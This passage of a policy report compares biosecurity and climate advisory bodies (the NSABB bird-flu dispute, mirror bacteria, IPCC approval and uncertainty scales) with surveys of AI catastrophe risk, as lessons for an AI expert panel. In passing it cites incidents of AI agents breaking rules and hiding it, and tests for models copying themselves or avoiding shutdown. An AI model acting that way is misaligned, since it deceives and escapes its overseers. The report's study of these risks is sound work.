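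| Could it soon help someone do harm? | No, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would it help public health? | It might improve the monitoring of outbreaks and the planning of vaccines | Probably not soon, and it might distract people from more important natural mutations |

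The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful information, which would damage cooperation on flu. Kawaoka thought the board had simply come to understand the public-health value of the work better, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Good advisers should change their minds when the evidence changes, so the reversal alone isn't a sign of pressure.

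### Osterholm's complaint and NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, thought NIH had tilted the meeting. His letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who oversaw the board, soon leaked. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports that he believed the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. (CIDRAP is Osterholm's own research centre, but its news service also covered NIH's side at length.)

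He complained mainly that the experts who told the board how easily others could copy the experiments did the same kind of research, and that its decision would affect them. He also objected that nobody who tracked H5N1 in animals in the field had told the board whether the data would help, and officials at two international agencies had told him that the data would change little without much more money. He called the classified briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard, because it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

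Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reproduces part of the letter, in which Osterholm quotes a flu virologist whom the board never heard. The virologist thought some outspoken colleagues were understating the risk, because many laboratories could recreate the viruses within weeks once the mutations were public. The virologist was undecided about the best policy, which makes the warning more persuasive. Osterholm also ran one of five flu research centres that NIH supported, so he was criticising an organisation that funded him.

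CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes Patterson's point-by-point reply. She said NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. He said he had tried to get other flu researchers invited, but Patterson said NIH had received no names from him. She pointed out that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had spoken for those who monitor the virus, and said many members had told her the briefing was thorough. In CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), she denies that NIH had any "right answer" in mind.

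Patterson was convincing about procedure, but less so about who had supplied the technical advice. When Osterholm asked for a disinterested expert on whether others could copy the work, she replied that the board's members were impartial experts. That doesn't help much if the members needed advice from specialists who all had a stake. The WHO official also represented an organisation that had already publicly supported publication.

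Nobody can tell whether a different list of speakers would have changed the result. If three of the 12 had voted the other way, the board would have split 9 to 9. NIH accepted the advice in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June. Nobody is known to have used them to cause harm, but both sides would have expected no harm in most years, so this is weak evidence about which side was right.

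### Two years without a meeting

The board met once more in November 2012, then not again for nearly two years. In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the board's 23 voting members that their service was over. CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* reports that they were the last of the original members, and that NIH had extended their terms several times. NIH called the change routine rotation. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that members' opinions had played a part, but admitted he had no objective evidence. Paul Keim, a former chair who was also leaving, firmly rejected the idea.

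Keim's explanation seems more likely, since a few members should have left each year and nobody had arranged for that. Relman was more upset that officials had ignored the board for two years while the science moved quickly. The board lost half its experience when the country especially needed it. Government laboratories had just mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and forgotten smallpox samples had turned up in a storeroom.

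In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The board, which by then had many new members, had to recommend what should replace the pause.

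### Measuring the risk

This time the board had an outside study to work from. NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for it, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the study's four parts: accidents, attacks on laboratories, misuse of published information, and benefits.

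For accidents, the consultants multiplied three things together:

risk = P(infection outside the lab) × P(outbreak escapes local control) × harm from a global outbreak

*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, which Casagrande (2016) presented to the board, compared each altered virus with its natural form. It estimated the chance of a laboratory infection by tracing how equipment and people could fail, then simulated what could follow. Work with the SARS virus was only 3% as likely to infect somebody as work with seasonal flu, largely because laboratories handled SARS more carefully. Few accidents even with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. But an altered flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would be riskier than any natural strain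 yet found. If somebody deliberately and secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, that would add as much risk as all the accidents.

NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, and Gryphon couldn't provide it. Suppose an alteration makes an experiment five times as likely to start a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. If the original chance was one in 10 million a year, the altered experiment would cause five deaths a year on average. If it was one in 10,000, the average would be 5,000. The relative risk is the same in both cases, but few people would make the same decision about whether to allow the experiment.

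Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on the study, blame missing data. They concluded that human error causes most of the risk, but found only one source that measured such error directly in biological laboratories, a survey of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota. So they used error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no full record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-security laboratories it had.

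The consultants therefore relied on the people whose work they were assessing. They asked researchers how often they ran experiments and how much virus they used, because nobody else knew. They also asked researchers about the benefits, but they contacted critics too and checked each side's arguments. This was a reasonable way to get facts from insiders, but nobody had accident records to check the answers against.

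Outsiders had little chance to find mistakes. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015), a biosecurity specialist at an arms control centre, complains of having less than a month to comment on the report's thousand pages, and managed to cover only the chapter on accidents.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

The board finished its recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance based on them, and that December the health department adopted a review process and NIH lifted the pause. Funding agencies had to send the most worrying proposals to a departmental panel, whose members the department did not name. The board had also recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, but Ritterson and Casagrande note that the White House guidance left this out.

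After Covid-19, more people wanted stricter rules for risky pathogen research. The White House issued a new policy in May 2024 that covered more experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the old rules, gave it an A minus. His main objection was that the public would still learn little about the risky projects officials reviewed (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024).

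In May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. Agencies may no longer fund seven broad kinds of experiment if the results could seriously harm society. A single new body will review borderline projects, and its members must have no conflicts of interest, though the policy does not define what counts as a conflict. But researchers still make the first judgement about their own work. If they say a project is harmless, the funding agency checks the claim,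 and the new body may audit up to a quarter of such claims each year.

Scientists on both sides of the old argument over risky pathogen research dislike the new policy. Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, said officials could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the government meant to discourage all sorts of research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

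The policy doesn't mention the NSABB. The board's official page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, listed five voting members out of a possible 25 in September 2026. It showed no meeting since November 2024 and no renewal of the two-year charter filed in April 2024. The board's last assignment was to advise on AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, a task that has become much more urgent. Federal law requires the board to exist, but there is no sign that anyone has asked it to meet.

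### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned of a large-scale risk from mirror bacteria, without waiting for a government to ask. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had hoped to, partly to learn how life works.

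Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and that funders should refuse to support any attempt, unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off many of their defences. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. They did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may make good drugs.

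Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards creating a mirror cell, so her warning went against her own interest. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, were defending finished papers that could greatly advance their careers.

The 38 authors also came from many fields. People who build synthetic cells know whether a mirror bacterium is possible, but immunologists and ecologists know better what it might do to a person or a forest, and those immunologists and ecologists had no mirror-cell projects to protect. Relman was also an author, ten years after leaving the board. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article and invited others to find mistakes, so readers could check the evidence themselves rather than trust a secret briefing.

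They also gave up fairly little by acting responsibly. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and most of the authors had never planned to make any. Even Adamala could carry on working with ordinary synthetic cells. Insiders might have been much less willing to stop if the first mirror bacterium had been a year away and worth billions of dollars.

The warning doesn't prove that the danger is real. The signatories chose to sign, so their agreement is little evidence of what other biologists think, and some had spent years warning about engineered pathogens. Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether to ban the research now. Still, the July 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding experiments to create mirror organisms. The mirror-life group got a restriction before there was anything to withhold, whereas the bird flu researchers and the board were arguing about results that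 already existed.

### What carries over to AI

Governments should ask experts about dangerous AI capabilities before a lab is ready to release a model with those capabilities. Once the model is ready, the lab's staff will have a finished project to defend, as Fouchier and Kawaoka did. It is easier for an engineer to agree in advance that a model should not be able to copy itself to other computers than to admit that a model about to go on sale is too dangerous.

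An AI panel will sometimes need evidence that it can't publish, such as exactly how a model helped a tester plan an attack. Outsiders will find such evidence hard to judge. One member called the briefing at the board's closed meeting useless, others called it thorough, and the public could not check who was right. The board did publish its vote and both sides' reasons. An AI panel could do the same, and also publish the names and interests of the specialists who advised it in private. Governments also need a secure way to share details with people who can fix a problem. The board's first recommendation failed partly because no such system existed.

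Insiders will still have to supply many of the facts, as they did for Gryphon, but regular records would let a panel check what they say. Compulsory reports of AI accidents and near misses, which Bengio has asked for, would provide such records, as the missing database would have for biology. Without them, assessors may still be borrowing error rates from other industries in ten years.

Whoever appoints a panel and calls its meetings can weaken it without dismissing anyone. The US health secretary appoints the NSABB's voting members, and an NIH employee approves every agenda. NIH paid for the bird flu research, yet Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, called the board independent. This arrangement can cause trouble even if officials act in good faith. An AI panel would be safer with fixed meeting dates, staggered terms and the power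 to choose its own witnesses. It should not answer to a ministry whose main job is to promote the AI industry.

The comparison with biology fails in some important ways. The US government pays for much of the research on dangerous pathogens, so it can stop a project by withholding money. It has no such control over frontier labs, which raise their money from investors and customers. Even in biology, officials would need new laws to stop all privately funded work, according to the 2026 policy.

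Biologists could also compare an altered flu virus with the natural strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. AI experts have no such baseline, so they are even less likely than Gryphon to agree on an absolute risk. A company can also withdraw or change a model that runs on its own computers, which a scientist can't do with a published paper. Open-weight models are more like the bird flu papers, because anyone can download and keep them.

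The mirror bacteria warning may be the hardest example for the AI field to follow. The biologists could name one thing that nobody should make, and hardly anyone lost money by agreeing. AI models become more capable in small steps, each of them useful and profitable. A lab researcher who wants to stop at one of those steps has to explain why they chose that one, usually to an employer that is about to sell the model.

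## What the climate panel shows about reaching consensus

Climate scientists have decades of practice at telling governments what experts agree on. Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Every six or seven years, it produces three large volumes on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Some people want to copy this model for AI.

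### From outline to approved summary

Governments control the beginning and end of the process, and scientists do most of the work in between. The procedures in IPCC (2013) run roughly as follows:

1. Experts and government representatives meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report, and settle its scope and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau that governments elect chooses from these lists and can add others. It must aim for a range of views, a balance of men and women, a mix of newcomers and old hands, and authors from developing countries.
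3. The authors write a first draft, mostly from published research. They must describe opposing views that have significant scientific support.
4. Outside experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks. After revisions, experts and governments review a second draft for at least eight more.
5. The authors finish the chapters and a short "summary for policymakers", and governments send written comments on the summary.
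6. Government delegates approve the summary line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each sentence.

The climate panel's authors answer review comments in writing, and the panel later publishes the comments and answers (IPCC, 2024). *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that 782 authors drew on 66,000 papers and received almost 200,000 comments for the latest full set of reports.

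The approval session usually takes a week. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck draws on years of watching the panel's meetings to describe what happens when a delegate objects to a sentence. The report's authors first suggest new wording. If a few countries are still unhappy, they huddle with the authors at the back of the room. If many are, the chair sends them to a "contact group" run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. When no wording satisfies everybody, governments can record their disagreement or delete the sentence.

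### What approval buys

A government that has approved every line of the summary can't easily call it foreign propaganda or bad science. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told world leaders in 2009 that their governments had "full ownership of its contents". Delegates to the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen findings that their own governments have approved. Campaigners use the summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck found that most of the comments government delegates make on the summary text make it clearer.

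Approving a climate panel report's summary doesn't commit a government to much. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this was not an endorsement of all its findings. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

### What approval costs

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on limiting climate change. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins had co-led its chapter on international agreements. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) describes how delegates reached his section at about ten on the final Friday night and refused to discuss it in the main room. The chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group deleted almost 75% of the text, including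 nearly all the explanations and examples, and in some cases one or two countries could get a sentence removed.

Several members of that group were their countries' negotiators at the UN climate talks, so the panel was asking them to approve an assessment of their own work. Stavins called this "an irreconcilable conflict of interest" and blamed the procedure, not the delegates. The chapter remained unchanged, but far fewer people read a chapter than a summary.

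The three scientists who chaired the working group replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), pointing out that the authors had agreed to the final text and calling it credible and useful. But authors who agree to a cut at one in the morning, when the alternative may be no section at all, have not necessarily changed their minds. The chairs themselves wrote that the summary represented the current consensus "between governments", which is different from a consensus among scientists.

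Authors sometimes win disputes with governments. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to the "carbon budget", which relates warming to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. *Changing climate change* reports that the chapter's authors had heard that objections were coming and prepared its wording carefully. Delegates approved the carbon budget, reportedly as their last item. A year later, authors saved a paragraph on climate justice by threatening to resign.

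Three cases can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that governments cut most heavily from passages about their own conduct. An AI panel that needed governments' approval would probably find it easier to agree on what models can do than on whether American chip controls or the EU's AI Act is working.

### Two scales for uncertainty

The IPCC's authors use two scales to show how sure they are. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both.

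To judge confidence, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is a judgement about how well supported a finding is, and readers shouldn't treat it as a probability.

Likelihood is a probability, and authors should normally give one for an event only if their confidence is high or very high:

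| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

One example is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The evidence consists mainly of arguments, laboratory tests and this year's incidents, in which nobody died, so "limited" seems right. Agreement is low, since the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave this a 12% chance and the median superforecaster 2.13%. Under the guidance, authors should report only those two ratings in such cases, so the entry would read "limited evidence, low agreement", with no level of confidence or likelihood.

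If the authors broke the rule and used the likelihood scale, the superforecasters' figure would count as "very unlikely" and the experts' as "unlikely". Neither term would help a minister much. "Very unlikely" covers both 0.01% and 9%, and a precaution can be worth taking against a risk of 1%.

The scales become more useful if the authors split the claim and rate causes and effects separately, as the guidance recommends. "AI agents sometimes break rules and hide it" could earn high confidence, because there have been several incidents and Bengio accepts that they happened, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. "People would be unable to stop a much more capable system that did this" would still be rated as having limited evidence and low agreement. An official could then see which step the experts disagree about.

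Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down their own estimates before the group discusses them. This takes little effort and would suit an AI panel well.

### The missing ice

A busy reader may take "limited evidence, low agreement" to mean that there is nothing to worry about. Something similar happened with sea level.

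The IPCC's 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by 2100. This range came from models of warming water, melting mountain glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea much faster. Scientists had seen this happen on a small scale in 2002, when much of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks and the glaciers behind it sped up. But no model could reproduce it, and experts did not agree on how much it might add to sea level rise.

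*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the panel's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from worse ones. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of the article, points out that the top of the range for sea-level rise was lower than in the panel's previous report, although scientists had since become less sure about the ice. The West Antarctic sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, and the 2007 summary didn't mention it. The panel could have asked specialists for their own estimates instead of relying on models known to be incomplete.

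Suppose there is a 90% chance that the sea rises by 40 centimetres, and a 10% chance that fast-moving ice adds another metre. The average rise is 50 centimetres, which is within the published range. But a city that built its sea wall for 59 centimetres would have a one in ten chance of flooding.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible for the projection, rejected the criticism along with Alley and other panel scientists. They replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that several of Oppenheimer's statements were misleading. The 2007 summary did state that its range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. It also warned that larger rises were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit.

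The panel disclosed the danger, but it put a number only on the part that scientists could model and described the rest in words, and people remember numbers. In 2021 the panel handled this better. It again gave a main range, but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and marked this as low confidence. An assessment panel can therefore put a figure on a disputed danger, as long as it doesn't insist that everyone believe the figure.

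### Do scientists avoid drama?

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues think the sea-level case is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an undramatic one. This is another case of inductive risk, in which the scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger.

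Their best evidence concerns sea level and Arctic ice. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than the models had predicted. The panel's projections also left out the carbon that frozen soil could release as it thaws. That soil holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

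Other predictions don't fit the pattern. Pielke compared the panel's first four reports with what happened and found that the first, from 1990, predicted too much warming and sea-level rise, while the next three predicted temperature well. On hurricanes, the panel's 2007 conclusions were slightly more alarming than those of a later group of ten specialists, and in 2012 the panel itself expressed low confidence that humans had made storms more intense.

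The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Several of the underestimates share a cause, because ice that melts faster than expected also raises the sea faster than expected. Oppenheimer co-wrote both the 2007 critique and the paper on least drama, so by Goldman's reasoning they are not two independent opinions. However, *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) reports another study that found the panel's sea-level projections too low.

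The charge of underestimation therefore holds for ice and sea level but not for climate science as a whole. The panel projected well where its models included the important processes, but its projections were too low where the models omitted one. That should worry anyone who wants a consensus statement on AI catastrophe, because nobody has a model of such a catastrophe that includes the important processes.

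It also matters whether the understatement comes from the search for agreement or from the habits of scientists. Oppenheimer and colleagues blame the first, which a panel can fix by changing its rules. Brysse and colleagues mainly blame the second, which would affect even a scientist writing alone. The climatologist James Hansen (2007) had a similar impression, recalling that scientists who played down the danger of a collapsing ice sheet seemed to do better at winning research money than those who warned of it. In AI, self-selection might lead a panel of safety researchers to overstate the risk and a panel of engineers from frontier labs to understate it.

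### The glaciers that were supposed to vanish

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake exaggerated a danger. A chapter in its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change included the claim that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many are far too thick to melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not properly follow up their comments.

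The panel admitted the error in January 2010, when climate scientists were already under attack over leaked emails. *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010) argued that a few mistakes among hundreds of sound statements did not weaken the main conclusions. The letter was right about that, but the panel's authority depends on readers trusting statements they can't check.

The UN secretary-general and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its report came out on 31 August 2010, according to Hicks and Ward (2013). The reviewers thought the process had worked well overall, but wanted stronger management, firmer handling of review comments and a policy on conflicts of interest. They also found that the volume on effects included some vague statements made with high confidence but little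 evidence.

The panel adopted many of these recommendations over the next two years. IPCC (2011) records one set of decisions, including changes to the review process. The panel introduced the conflict-of-interest rules described earlier, tightened its rules on sources outside scientific journals and set up a procedure for correcting errors. The 2010 guidance on confidence and likelihood also addressed the reviewers' criticisms.

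The glacier claim was in a chapter and never reached the summary. Governments accept chapters without going through them line by line, so hardly anyone had to agree to it. The sea-level range had the opposite problem, because it contained only what a large group could agree on. An AI panel could make both mistakes in one report if it negotiated every word of the summary and checked the chapters carelessly.

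### The panel in 2026

The IPCC is now in its seventh cycle, which began in 2023. In August 2025 it chose 664 experts from 111 countries to write the three main volumes. Governments had approved the outlines that spring, but by the end of the year they still could not agree whether the volumes should be ready for the UN's next review of climate action, in 2028. Oweke (2026) observes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

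The United States sent no delegation to the meeting that approved the outlines. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the country to leave the panel, along with 65 other international bodies. American scientists can still take part, and a group of universities has nominated some of them, but their government won't help approve the text. The main benefit of line-by-line approval is that governments can't easily disown the result, and this doesn't apply to a government that has left. Such an absence would matter even more for an AI panel, since most of the leading AI labs are American.

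### How much of this AI can copy

Climate scientists share a theory, though they disagree about ice sheets and clouds. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and scientists have measured its concentration in the air continuously since 1958. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a more capable model's goals or behavior. They also have no long record to test one against, and the systems change while researchers are studying them.

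Much of the best evidence about AI is private. The IPCC lets authors use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it. An AI panel with the same rule could not use a frontier lab's internal test results unless the lab showed them to outside reviewers. The rule might help the panel press labs for more openness, but until they agreed, the panel would have to leave out some of the most important evidence.

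Speed is another problem, because the UN's new AI panel has to report every year. If it copied the IPCC's two eight-week reviews, waiting for comments would take almost a third of the year, and the panel would still need time to read them and negotiate the text. A slower cycle would be worse, since a panel that had started a seven-year report in 2019 would have chosen its outline three years before ChatGPT came out.

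In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), then at Stanford University, argues that AI researchers should still try to reach consensus. He says the field has ways to produce and summarise evidence, but no established way to work out what scientists agree on. He wants the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to take this on. The conference could begin with a standing working group, a special category for papers on AI policy, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

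He sensibly starts with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to rely on and whether a law should single out models by the computing power used to train them. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it.

That reply works for measurement, which NeurIPS researchers know as well as anyone, but less well for catastrophe. Field recruited respondents mostly from NeurIPS authors, and most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. A vote of the membership on whether AI could escape human control would partly measure who had studied the question. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that seeking consensus can cause those risks to be overlooked.

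NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it can manage this conflict of interest much the way it manages conflicts among its paper reviewers. But its rules for reviewers mostly stop researchers from judging their friends and colleagues. They weren't designed for a question on which many members share the same employers and financial stake in the answer.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants liked the IPCC's structure and the idea of several teams building separate models of AI risk while one body compared the results. But they had doubts about copying the panel, because they worried that governments had pushed it towards cautious estimates and that AI developers and their governments would have similar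 reasons to make the risks look small.

Stavins's experience shows that the worry about pressure is well founded. But Jackson and colleagues also write that the panel's reports have historically understated the pace of climate change. That claim is too sweeping, because the panel has a good record on temperature. AI developers also don't always gain from making risks look small, as the section on conflicts of interest explained.

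A more basic difficulty raised at the workshop was that nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past events, as climate modellers do when they run their models on past decades and compare the results with the weather records. If several teams' models agreed, it might only mean that the teams had started from the same assumptions. The participants suggested testing small parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with the result of a randomised trial.

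They also thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update in addition to those on fixed dates. The IPCC has never had to work that way, because the climate doesn't change much between meetings. An AI panel would need authors on call all year and a quick way to withdraw a conclusion that a new model had made obsolete.

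## How to advise when AI experts disagree

An expert panel on AI that cannot agree on a statement about catastrophic risk still has to advise governments. Its advice should depend on how much the experts disagree and what they disagree about.

### How wide the disagreement is

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report how likely they thought "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. Each person saw one of three wordings:

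| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction, so the last figure should be no higher than the first, but the median was twice as high. Wording made an even bigger difference to dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the chance that they could take over every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116.

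The respondents also disagreed widely with one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers to the first wording and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable AI also gave a median of 5%, so worried volunteers probably didn't produce the result.

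That doesn't make 5% a good forecast. Someone who has barely considered a question may say 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The same respondents thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, but it took three years.

A survey that asked different questions gives a different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. The survey also included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that respondents mostly did not name extinction. Both surveys could be right, since a researcher can put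 the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, points out that only 4% of those invited answered this one.

Opinion among AI researchers seems to have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those surveyed this autumn favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them may exaggerate the change.

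Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

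### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more careful argument would bring the two sides together. It recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

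Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

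Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The institute therefore asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one.

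But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. One reason is that people can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and the alternative would raise it to 29.7%. The average is still where they started:

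0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics putting the chance at 90% and concerned participants at 88%. Sceptics saw a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as causing a collapse in population or well-being. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

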